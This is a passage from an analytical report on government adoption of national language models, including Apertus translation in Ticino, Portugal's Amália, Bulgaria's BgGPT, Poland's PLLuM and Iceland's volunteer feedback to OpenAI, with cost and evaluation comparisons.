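These sums leave out the cost of making the model. The processor time used to adapt GaMS3 was worth about 360,000 euros. Even if GaMS3 were free to run, it would have to replace Gemini 2.5 Flash for more than 100 million pages to recover that cost, which would take one such ministry about a century. Hundreds of offices could share the model, but they could also download a foreign one for free. So price can justify running an open model, but it hardly justifies building one.

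The workstation also protects against an interruption like the one in June 2026. For a service that has to work every day, 960 dollars a month is a modest price for that protection.

### Translation in Ticino

The Swiss canton of Ticino has the best-documented government use of a national model. Its employees translate between Italian, German, French, Spanish, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, often in documents with personal information. Before using online tools such as DeepL, they must remove any confidential details by hand. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton's computing centre therefore installed graphics processors and a translation tool built on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus.

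The manual work probably costs far more than the tokens. If a clerk paid 30 dollars an hour spends two minutes removing names from a page before it is translated, that work costs a dollar, over 300 times the price of translating the page with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Artificialy, which built the tool, trained the model further on translation examples and then on feedback from people. In the company's own tests, the model's score rose from 90 to 94 per cent. The unadapted 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 92 per cent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 per cent. The company was selling the product, and the scores come without details of the test. Still, the result is plausible because translation is a narrow task for which good examples exist. It also fits SEA-LION's experience that users often want a smaller model.

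Ticino did not need a Swiss model just to keep data confidential, since Mixtral, the open-weight Mistral model that Artificialy's tool used before, can also run inside the canton. Ticino's head of user support said that Apertus's open training data and respect for copyright were important reasons for switching to it. These are advantages of a fully open model, and a regional government in another country could also get them by downloading Apertus.

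The test was to start with around 100 employees shortly after the March 2026 announcement. Ibrahim reports that by September the canton had decided to move its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, with the migration office benefiting most. Neither account includes the number of employees who now use it or the number of pages they translate.

The numbers are better for Apertus as a whole. Users had downloaded it more than four million times by September, and its community manager, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 deployments and over 100 adapted versions. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one developer's software may fetch the same model many times. The deployment count is more meaningful, although it does not separate trials from daily work.

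Some companies remain unconvinced. The Zurich agency Liip has run Apertus since September 2025 in ZüriCityGPT, its demonstration assistant for questions about the city. It found version 1.5 more useful and more likely to indicate when it lacks information. But the model still lags behind commercial ones in keeping every part of an answer to what the sources support, which Liip considers most important. Some errors had other causes. For example, a wrong answer about Zurich's population arose partly because the search software had picked an old source. By September 2026, Liip had not used Apertus in any client's project.

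### Portugal, Bulgaria and Poland

Planned uses for Amália include a teaching assistant, a guide to museums and monuments, a digital assistant for public services and decision support for the navy, according to The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*. The project's coordinator had already ruled out a public chatbot, as ECO News reported in *Amália project does not envisage a “chatbot-type” application* (2025). Amália is meant to work inside other people's software, so most citizens will use it only if a public body builds something with it.

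NOVA FCT (2025) announced that researchers and students could try the base version from October 2025 through IAedu, a platform for universities. After the full release, the government's page, *AMALIA* (2026), described uses in public administration as "already being explored" but gave no number of users. In September a minister said that the next phase would take the prototype to public service counters (Caçador). The state's technology agency is to fund and carry out this phase, and the work will continue in 2027 (Tek Notícias' *AMÁLIA avança para a próxima fase de desenvolvimento com agentes de IA* (2026)).

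In the summer of 2026, the download page for one version of Amália showed only 837 downloads over the previous month, though other versions may have had more, and a single download could serve a whole ministry. The page also warns developers to test the model for their own task before putting it into service, and to connect it to reliable documents whenever facts matter. Using the model at a public service counter would require both steps.

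Amália's critics mostly doubt that anyone will use it. Ledo thinks getting people to adopt Amália, maintaining it and proving it useful may be harder than developing it was. The Next Web similarly says that sovereign AI often stalls after release. The government can answer these doubts by publishing how many questions Amália receives at the counters and how often officials have to correct it.

Bulgaria has also brought a national model into public offices. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, built BgGPT first on a Mistral model and later on Google's Gemma, and has worked with the National Revenue Agency to use it there. Poland, a larger country, chose its PLLuM models for an assistant in mObywatel, the government's app for citizens, and the city of Gdynia has tested them in its offices. Millions of Poles have the app, but they don't necessarily use the assistant, and reliable figures for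 regular use of BgGPT or PLLuM are hard to find.

### Iceland's work with OpenAI

Iceland tried to improve a commercial model instead of building one. Its president and several ministers visited OpenAI in 2022, and the company announced a partnership with the government alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, organized about 40 volunteers to work on the model's Icelandic. They asked it questions, rated its answers and wrote better ones, and OpenAI used this feedback in training.

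This method can correct grammar, tone and local manners with far fewer examples than pretraining needs. It is less suited to adding knowledge, because a few dozen people can't write down everything a model should know about Iceland. For that, the country also needs to make its books, newspapers and public records available.

It is hard to tell how much the volunteers achieved. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives a score of 76.5 per cent on the MMLU questions in Icelandic, compared with 85.5 in English and 80.9 in Latvian, although Latvia had no such partnership. But the questions were machine translations, which are often faulty in Icelandic, and a multiple-choice test would not show whether the model's grammar had improved. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the volunteers' feedback, and neither OpenAI nor Miðeind seems to have published one. GPT-4's successors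 write better Icelandic, but they also improved in languages whose speakers gave no such feedback.

The arrangement was cheap for Iceland, and the improvements went straight into a product that people already used. But OpenAI kept control of the model. Iceland got no copy to run if the service was interrupted, no protection for confidential files and no guarantee that later versions would keep what the volunteers had taught the model. Estonia's offer of text to Meta has the same weakness.

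A country can reduce the risk by giving its text and tests to every developer instead of one. Iceland has largely done this with its main text collection, and Miðeind publishes a ranking of models on Icelandic tests. Iceland also works with Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In November 2025, its education ministry and Anthropic announced a trial that gives teachers access to Claude.

Good tests also protect a country that only buys access. On the Estonian trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18 points below the version it replaced. A ministry that runs such a test before accepting an upgrade can, if the new version does worse, keep using the older one for as long as the supplier offers it, or move to a competitor.
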